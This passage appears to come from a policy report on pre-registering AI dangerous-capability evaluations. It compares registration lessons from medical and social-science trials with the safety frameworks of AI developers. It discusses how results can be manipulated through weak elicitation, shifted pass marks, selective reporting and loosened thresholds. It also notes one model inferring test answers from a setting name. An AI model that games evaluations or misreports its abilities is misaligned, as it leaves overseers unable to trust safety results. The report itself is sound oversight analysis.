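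Protection remained at 60 per cent or more even when a cheating researcher strategically chose which setup to register, so waiting for a new model blocks most of this manipulation but lets a substantial share through. The experiment concerned sorting text, and it is unclear whether setups that hide a dangerous ability would carry over between models more often or less often.

A developer with a model ready to launch cannot wait for its next model, but it could let an outside body hold the test questions until it has registered its plan, as in the invented test. The developer then could not rehearse with them. Carro and colleagues suggest another deterrent, having reviewers comment on the plan and require small changes, so that a team that had secretly finished the test would have to run it again. Run records can also help establish the order of events. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model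 Honesty Evaluation*, the records identify the version of the test code that produced them, and the researchers published hashes of the records. Faking that order would require fabricating hours of model output. But such records cannot reveal an earlier run that the developer never disclosed.

A developer could also register many plans and report only one. If it filed a separate plan for each of five independent runs and published only the lowest score, the 55 per cent model would again pass 70 per cent of the time, and the published result would have a genuine registration. A single public register for each model would expose this, as trial registries aim to do in medicine. The register could list the number and date of every plan while keeping the contents sealed. The developer would then have to account for each plan in the model report, and readers would notice any plan without a result.

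The last problem is a test with questions so hard, or a threshold so high, that even a dangerous model would score below the threshold and pass. Kaur's remedy is a *positive control*, a reference model that is known to have the dangerous ability and takes the same test. If the reference model also scores below 50 per cent, the test cannot distinguish the two models, and the new model's low score is no reassurance. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability in them. A registration could require the developer to report the control's score alongside the new model's. For an ability that no model yet has, human experts are probably the best substitute. If the experts cannot reach the threshold, a model's failure to reach it does not show that the model is less capable than they are.

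## What pre-registration has changed in research

Medical researchers have had to register many of their trials for about two decades, and psychologists and economists have adopted the practice more recently. It is still uncertain how much registration changes the results researchers report. There is much better evidence that it lets outsiders catch changes to a study's plan if they check for them.

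### Fewer successes in heart trials

Researchers normally judge a treatment by its trial's *primary outcome*, a main measure such as the number of heart attacks. A benefit is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

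One explanation is that researchers without a registration could measure many things and present the most favourable as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other measure of heart health showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the main result, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

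This is a before-and-after comparison, however, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for one alternative explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because placebos were about equally common in both periods. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show that registration caused the change.

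Twelve of the 25 later trials had started by 1996, so their researchers could not have registered them in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry created by a 1997 law. For these trials, "registered" means only that the entry came before the published paper.

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

A journal accepts or rejects a *registered report* based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

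Some of this gap may reflect who chooses the format, since researchers with doubtful hypotheses have good reason to prefer a journal that will publish the study even if the hypothesis fails. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. To get the benefit of both, an AI developer would have to register its tests and commit to publishing every result.

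In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published between 2018 and 2021. They looked for *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. P-hacking tends to leave a surplus of results just past the cut-off for significance. Registered trials showed no meaningful difference from unregistered ones, but registered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

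These economists were not randomly assigned to write a plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one. But careful researchers are presumably also more likely to register, and registration alone made no visible difference, so it is somewhat more plausible that the detail in the plans helped. If the same holds for AI, little would change if a developer registered only that it would test a model for biological risks in March.

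### Checking reports against plans

A registration can expose a changed plan even if it does not prevent one. In medicine, the best-known example is *outcome switching*, in which researchers report a different measure of success from the one they registered, without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. It compared each report with a public protocol from before the trial began or, if there was none, with the registry entry.

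All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change, so the team counted disclosed changes as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had at least one discrepancy. Researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, more than five per trial on average.

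The 87 per cent includes some minor lapses, since one missing secondary outcome could be enough to count. Thirteen trials, or 19 per cent, had a more serious failure because they left out a planned primary outcome altogether. Switching outcomes does not always make a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching affected statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

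Readers could not easily have noticed any of this from the published papers, because a paper does not list the outcomes it leaves out. Checking one trial took one to seven hours, and at least three people reviewed each outcome. The checking also required expertise. Even editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected one of the team's findings because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

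Psychologists found a similar problem in studies that carried a pre-registration badge. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 such studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample sizes, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. Some may have been sensible, but a reader who trusted the badge would not have known about the undisclosed ones.

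Even leading advocates of pre-registration have made false claims about it. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported in *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* that rigorous methods, including pre-registration, had allowed four laboratories to replicate new findings in 86 per cent of attempts. The paper stated that its analyses were pre-registered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer disputed this after examining the project's records. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, citing, among other problems, the lack of pre-registration for the analyses behind its main claim. Protzko and colleagues accepted that their statement about pre-registration was wrong but disagreed with the journal's other concerns.

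The laboratories had registered plans for individual experiments, but not for the overall analysis that produced the headline result. A developer could make the same mistake by registering each of its tests but not the rule for combining them into an overall judgment of the model.

### How journals responded

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials:

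| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish its letters, by which time many readers would have finished with the original papers. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its reported outcomes, from the *British Medical Journal*.

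The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration and protocol. *JAMA* considered errors in a registry the responsibility of the people who ran it. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their papers reported several unplanned ones.

*Annals* said that it relied mainly on protocols because registry entries could be vague or out of date. This has some merit, since such entries can make an honest paper look wrong. But none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. When the team requested one that the journal had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* later began requiring protocols to be published with all future trials, and said it had already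 planned the change.

The journals had less reason than outsiders to look for discrepancies, because each one reflected badly on their editing. An AI developer that checked its model reports against its own registrations would have a similar conflict of interest. Who else could do the checking depends on the law and on independent auditors.

### Finding results that never appeared

Missing results are much easier to detect than switched outcomes. A 2007 US law requires researchers to report the results of many trials to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote software that searched the whole registry for overdue trials. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Researchers had reported results on time for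 1,722 of these trials (41 per cent), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523.

With a public register of AI tests, a simple program could likewise find tests with no reported results without anyone having to read the plans. To find a loosened pass mark, someone would still have to read closely, as the COMPare team did.

A registry can reveal missing results only for the trials it lists. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials at seven universities and found that researchers had registered only 64 per cent of them in advance. The trials reached their main completion dates between 2014 and 2017, years after the law took effect.

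The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine those responsible for a late trial more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. Companies were more likely than universities and other non-government organisations to report on time. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31 per cent.

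Enforcement has increased only slightly since then. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed eight formal notices and no fines by July 2026. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more letters, sent in October. In March the agency had reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report. An internal FDA analysis found that 29.6 per cent of the studies that very probably had to report results had still submitted none. The figure in DeVito and colleagues' study was 36 per cent, so reporting may have improved, but the two analyses did not select trials in exactly the same way.

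Outsiders still do much of the monitoring. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a website that lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. It does this because, according to its paper *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The registry lets outsiders see which results are due without the sponsors' cooperation.

### An experiment with language models

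*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* provides the evidence closest to AI testing. It examines whether setups that produce a false finding on one model also do so on the next. Its overall protection rates, 74 and 73 per cent, combine results from models that already existed when the researchers registered their plan with results from models released later.

In the diet task, a language model read food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged on which day of each pair the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half of the pairs, so the researchers counted a setup as producing a false finding if the model chose the second day at least 53 per cent of the time. In the peer-review task, they counted a setup as producing a false finding if the model attributed at least 3 of the 100 reviews to AI.

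The researchers first tried 11 setups on 14 existing models. Twelve of the models gave a false finding with at least one setup. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered the setups, the cut-offs and a rule for choosing future models. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and five more followed by the end of May. Across both tasks, the results were:

| Model on which a setup gave a false finding | Next model tried | False findings | Did not carry over |
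|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 14 existing models | Another existing model | 47 | 33 (70%) |
| The last existing model | The first released after registration | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| A model released after registration | A later release | 13 | 10 (77%) |

Only the middle row is the registered test of the method, and seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 97 per cent. The last existing model, GPT 5.4, was missing from the registered list of models because it had come out shortly before. The researchers disclosed this, and readers can check whether it mattered. The conclusion does not depend on the late addition, because starting instead from GPT 5.3 Chat, the previous model, gives five false findings, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20.

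The protection rates are easier to interpret alongside the overall rate of false findings. In the diet task, about 24 per cent of all valid combinations of model and setup produced a false finding. A setup that had just produced one on the previous model did so again on the new model 27 per cent of the time, so searching for a favourable setup on the old model gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the new one. Searching gave more of an advantage in the peer-review task, where 26 per cent of such setups produced a false finding again, compared with about 12 per cent of all combinations.

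Using a newer model would not have been enough without the commitment, because four of the six later models still gave a false finding with at least one setup, and a researcher free to search again could have found one. The method also did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers added a real difference to the diet data, the next model detected it about as often as the original model on a second attempt. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days.

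This is stronger causal evidence than the comparisons from medicine and psychology. The researchers knew the right answers and applied identical setups to successive models, so the results do not depend on which people chose to register. But the dishonest researcher was imaginary, so the experiment shows only how much manipulation a registration would block if people followed it. COMPare and Claesen et al. found that real researchers often depart from their plans without saying so.

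### How an AI developer differs from a trial sponsor

The *sponsor* of a clinical trial is the organisation or person that starts and controls it. Drug companies sponsor many trials of their own products, so it is not unusual for an AI developer to test its own models. But sponsors face constraints that developers mostly do not. DeVito and colleagues explain that US law makes the sponsor responsible for keeping the registry entry accurate and for reporting the results. A drug company also has to convince a regulator before it can sell a new medicine, while a developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model.

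A clinical trial is also harder to hide than an automated AI test. It involves patients, doctors and an ethics committee and can take years, so a company could hardly run five in secret and register the most favourable. A developer can run an automated test five times in a day on its own computers, and perhaps only a few employees would know.

In 2005, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would no longer consider unregistered trials, which gave researchers a strong reason to register. Publishers have less influence over AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, propose that AI research venues require pre-registration, which none did at the time. Even if all the venues agreed, a developer could still publish its model reports on its own website, where no editor can reject them.

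The most important difference between drug sponsors and AI developers is the result they hope for. A sponsor usually wants to find an effect, because that means its drug works, while a developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes not to find it, because then it can release the model without further precautions. Medical researchers took a fall in positive results as a sign that registration might be working. For dangerous-ability tests, the equivalent sign would be a rise in the number of models that reach the threshold.

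A drug sponsor already has a reason to try hard, because a careless trial may fail to show that a good drug works and lose the sponsor a great deal of money. Careless elicitation, however, helps an AI developer's model pass, so registering a minimum level of effort matters more for developers than for sponsors.

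## What AI developers commit to before they test a model

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework. Each framework covers every model its company builds until the next revision, so it is more general than a pre-registration, which covers one test of one model. A framework can still settle some of the same things in advance.

### Five frameworks compared

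The table shows how far each framework specifies six things that a full registration would set in advance. The first two columns are based on the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July and on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other columns rely mainly on METR's comparison from December 2025, and those companies may have changed their wording since.

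| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Mostly in words | Mostly in words | In words | In words | Partly in numbers |
| Tasks | Not fixed | Kinds of test | Reference scenarios | Threat scenarios | Benchmarks |
| Elicitation effort | "Significant effort" | Methods, but no minimum | General commitment | General commitment | No commitment found |
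| Pass mark | Not fixed | Set before testing, but not in the framework | No number | No number | Numbers it "may utilize" |
| Timing | Risk report every 3–6 months | Before release | Stated | Stated | Not stated |
| Consequence | Planned precautions, with delay in some cases | Safeguards before release | Conditions for halting release and development | Conditions for halting release and development | Conditions for halting release |

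Most of the thresholds leave a lot to interpretation. Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model whose help to people with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". One of Meta's scenarios involves a small group with low or moderate skills that can "consistently" carry out complex biological laboratory work. Anyone testing for this scenario has to choose the laboratory work, the number of participants and the success rate that counts as consistent.

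xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most other companies, according to METR, which should make its pass marks easier to check. But METR did not find a commitment to full elicitation or a testing schedule in xAI's framework, so the company could stay below its limits by testing badly.

OpenAI comes closest to registering its threshold scores. Before release it runs automated tests, each with an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework doesn't list these scores, however, so when OpenAI introduces a new test, outsiders may first see its indicative threshold in the model report, next to the result. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", so a score above the indicative threshold isn't decisive. The group can ask for further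 study, such as a laboratory trial, and OpenAI's leaders can override the group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, describes the same combination of preset scores and judgment.

OpenAI aims to elicit as much from a model as a determined attacker could. It uses the most capable settings, the best tools available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Unlike the hypothetical registration for the virology test, this method includes no minimum for staff or time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a minimum number of weeks for testing, so outsiders could not tell from their frameworks whether a developer had rushed.

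The firmest commitment is OpenAI's promise not to release a model that reaches its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. Anthropic lists the precautions it plans at each threshold and, separately, stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. It commits to delaying development if necessary when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures. Anthropic accepts that it often won't know whether either condition is met, and outsiders will usually know even less.

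### A biological threshold, from wording to result

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already treated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, as High in biology, so the main question for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was whether it had reached Critical.

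OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four current tests for this, all based on laboratory data that the model had to predict:

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, version that does not refuse | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| How mutations would change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
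| How well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations would appear next in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

Astra did not cross any of the four thresholds. The framework had left several choices open, including which tests to use. All four tests measure a substitute for the ability that matters. OpenAI considers the fourth test relevant because a more advanced ability to predict how viruses evolve could help someone design a pathogen. A biologist who thought that test was a poor substitute could object only after seeing the result.

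The framework also didn't specify the pass marks. OpenAI writes that setting them was difficult for three of the tests, and that it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the pass marks preliminary and expects to change them. The company had started work on replacing its older tests before it began testing Astra, but it doesn't say when it set the pass marks, so readers can't tell whether its staff knew any of Astra's scores when they chose 0.75.

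The framework also did not specify how many of the four thresholds a model must cross before it counts as Critical. Astra crossed none, so any reasonable rule would have given the same answer. The exact thresholds also mattered little, because the closest score was 12 per cent below its threshold and the better of the two coronavirus scores would have had to rise by two-thirds to reach its threshold. A future model that crosses two of the four will be much harder to classify, and OpenAI could make that decision easier to trust by publishing a rule now.

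Finally, OpenAI had to decide which version's score to report. The ordinary version of Astra scored higher on the human protein than the version that does not refuse. OpenAI made the cautious choice and put the higher score in its table, but pre-registration would have required it to do so.

Refusals matter more in another of OpenAI's biological tests, TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Its threshold is 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. Astra scored 48.4 per cent, or 63.5 per cent after an adjustment for refusals, both above the threshold. If the threshold had been 55 per cent, the result would have depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

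### An AI-research threshold

Developers also track whether a model could speed up AI research, because dangerous abilities might then emerge faster than anyone could test for them. Until February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That month, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

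The wording left out almost everything a registration would specify, including the tasks, the score, and whose opinion would count if the evidence was subjective. Two researchers could agree on everything Opus 4.6 had done and still disagree about whether it could replace a junior colleague, because one might be thinking of the colleague's coding and the other of their ability to notice a flawed experiment.

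The current policy is more precise. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress at least doubles in speed, automating research plausibly explains much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two years' progress, at the earlier rate, made in one year. Suppose developers normally triple the computing power they use each year, and their methods become three times as efficient. Together, these changes equal a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power. Two years at that rate would give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so progress has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one.

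But the policy does not name the measure of AI capabilities to which this rule applies. Suppose two indexes each combine many tests into one score, and the largest yearly gain on both used to be 10 points. If models now gain 24 points a year on the first index and 18 on the second, progress has more than doubled on the first but falls short of the threshold on the second. Anthropic could choose either index after seeing both results. It would also have to judge how much of the increase came from automation and how much from additional staff or computing power. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads can't be used to decide which index to choose or what caused the increase.

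Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the threshold and the company removes important information from its public risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment. In July the company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's equivalent thresholds show the same trade-off between relevance and precision. A model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI decided in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 did not reach this level. One sign of the Critical level is easier to measure because it has a fixed baseline and ratio. It is met when AI brings about a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of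 the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. However, OpenAI could confirm this acceleration only after it had lasted for months, which would be late to start taking precautions.

### How outside reviewers grade the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The institute found that the companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

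The gaps differ between companies. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. It also asks Meta to set up audits of its framework. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

It found no procedure at xAI for deciding about release once a threshold is crossed. METR had listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, so a company can evidently write down a condition without establishing how to apply it. xAI received the lowest grade of the five, even though it relies more on numbers than most.

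STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives a more specific way to judge a model report. OpenAI's descriptions of its four tests for Critical biology would probably get half a point on the criterion about interpreting scores, because they give the score that would count as a warning but not whether OpenAI set it before or after running the test. OpenAI's framework defines indicative thresholds as predetermined, so the company could probably get the other half point by including the date it set each one.

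STREAM also asks developers to state what evidence would have falsified their conclusion about risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Publishing those conditions before testing, or giving them to a third party, would let outsiders check them against the results.

### What developers have committed to in advance

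Developers have occasionally recorded a prediction or a promise before the result was known. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's success rate on a set of coding problems before training had finished, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was accurate, which suggests that developers can sometimes predict a score well enough to register the prediction in advance. But OpenAI disclosed the forecast together with the result, and the forecast concerned a useful skill that the company had no reason to understate.

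When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it publicly promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did so for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold that would have required such a report. Outsiders could check this promise because it specified both what Anthropic would publish and when it would have to. Anthropic still has some discretion, since it decides which models are "clearly" more capable.

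Reusing a test can work much like pre-registering it. OpenAI discussed TroubleshootingBench in its GPT-5.6 report two months before it released Astra, so it could not have designed the questions around Astra's weaknesses. It also kept the gene-therapy virus test from its earlier set. Reuse gives less protection if the company can drop a test once a model does badly on it.

OpenAI handled that problem well when it retired two other biological tests, because it still reported Astra's scores on them. In one, Astra had to find the single protein out of five that would bind to a target, and it scored 0 per cent against a threshold of 30 per cent. In the other, it had to design DNA sequences that bound better than those from a free design program, and it did so in 11 per cent of comparisons against a threshold of 90 per cent. Readers can therefore see that replacing the tests did not change the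 verdict.

A registered forecast would also have been useful for the protein result. Astra scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. Picking one of the five proteins at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. Against a forecast of, say, 10 per cent, that zero would have stood out as a possible fault in the test.

Fixed commitments have also allowed a company to report its own lapses. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between rounds of tests, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The current policy's wording is "significant effort", which sets no deadline that the company could report missing.

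Anthropic's current policy includes something close to a deviation log for safeguards, though not for tests. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. To extend this rule to tests, Anthropic would have to describe its next round of testing in each risk report and later explain any differences.

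Among outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute registers elicitation guidelines before it runs its tests, and academic researchers have registered a protocol for models that did not yet exist. An evaluation of Astra shows why this would be useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model before its release. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. It roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9 against 66.5 per cent) and did worse than it on a third test (61.6 against 67.6 per cent). An evaluator that had not said in advance which test mattered most could truthfully emphasise any of these results.

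A developer may decline to clear a model even if it has not registered its evaluations. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, an unwelcome result that required safeguards even for use inside the company. It paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied. But in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising its framework after Astra came close to the threshold. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards were sufficient when it already had a model that needed them.

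### Why developers leave room for judgment

Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail. When it stopped naming tests in its policy in 2024, it argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger precautions for a model that is still far from dangerous. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

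OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI suspected that such knowledge had inflated the score, so it built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. If OpenAI had been bound to use only the original test, it would have learned much less about what the model could do with unfamiliar software.

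These are good reasons not to write specific tests into a policy that may last for years, but much weaker reasons not to deposit a plan with a trusted third party before each round of testing. The developer could still use new tests for every model, and could replace a faulty one halfway through if it explained why. The plan would prevent it only from changing the standard unnoticed after it knew the result.

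A deposit would also leave room for unanticipated evidence. Staff could still treat a model as dangerous even if it stayed below every registered threshold. OpenAI already leans this way, since it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Staff could also clear a model that had crossed a threshold, for example because the test was too cautious, but they would have to publish their reasons.

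Confidentiality is another reason for caution, but Anthropic already has people it could trust with a test plan. Its policy gives at least 200 employees each full risk report, and gives any outside reviewers a version with only legally necessary redactions. But the reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after staff have run the tests and written their conclusions. If Anthropic sent these reviewers its test plan a few months earlier, they could compare the plan with the report.

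Deciding when the developer should deposit its plan is harder. Developers test interim versions of a model during training, as OpenAI did with the protein test. Its staff noticed that some of these versions had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one protein was correct. Interim tests may therefore give staff a good idea of the final score, so a plan deposited the day before the final test would offer little protection. The developer would have to deposit the plan before the first interim test and record any later changes, along with the scores it had seen by then.

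A deposit would help least with AI research, where the main difficulty is finding a good measure. Depositing its choice of index and baseline would prevent Anthropic from later switching to more convenient ones, but the original choice might still be poor. The company could also register part of a subjective assessment. To assess whether a model could replace a researcher, it could specify in advance which employees it would ask, the exact wording of the question and the share of "yes" answers that would count as crossing the threshold.

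## How published thresholds and tests have been changed

AI developers revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions fixed faults, and others loosened a standard when a model was close to it. To tell the difference, outsiders need to know exactly what the developer changed and what it knew about its models at the time.

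### Test, threshold and consequence

Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that solves at least half the questions in a virology test until it has added strong safeguards. Its new model solves 55 per cent. The company could change the test by using harder questions, the threshold by raising it to 60 per cent, or the promised consequence by deciding that weaker safeguards are enough. Any of these changes would let it release the model sooner.

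Pre-registration would expose a change to the test or the threshold, because the plan contains both. It protects much less against a change to what the developer promises to do after each result. A full registration includes those promises, but the developer takes them from its framework. If the developer weakens the framework in May and registers a test in June, the registration will accurately record the weaker promise. Outsiders can detect the change only by comparing dated public versions of the framework.

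### A narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. One level, ASL-3, was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and it included a security standard to prevent theft of the model. At first, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

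Anthropic argued that models at this level did not need protection against these insiders. It saw the main biological danger as large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which they were more likely to do by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than through a theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This is a reasonable argument about amateurs, but a thief could also publish the model, after which anyone could use it without safeguards. Anthropic called the revision "minor", but that depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, and the company gave no number.

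Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy and a changelog entry, so outsiders could see the new wording. They could not tell from either whether the company had relaxed a security requirement it already met or one it would otherwise have missed at launch. Registered plans for Opus 4's biological tests would have helped to show whether Anthropic knew the results by 14 May, but not whether its security had met the old standard. To establish that, outsiders would have needed a dated statement, preferably from an auditor, comparing the company's security with the old standard.

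In Anthropic's favour, it was adding safeguards overall. Anthropic said it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed them.

The company had dropped a related promise a few weeks earlier. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The policy in force when Opus 4 came out had no public definition of ASL-4. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company decided to abandon this approach on 31 March 2025 because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. The entry for that date on the company's updates page describes the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but does not mention the original promise.

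### AI-research tests that gave way to judgment

Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance. It listed placeholder tasks for testing a model's ability to work autonomously, meant to represent two to eight hours of expert work. It also required the company to use 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level.

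In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks with ones it considered better without first amending its policy. It disclosed the change in October, after the tests, and conceded that one reading of the policy would have required an amendment. A public pre-registration would have revealed the change as soon as the results came out. In its new policy that month, Anthropic removed the prespecified tests, the 1 per cent figure and the buffer, and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

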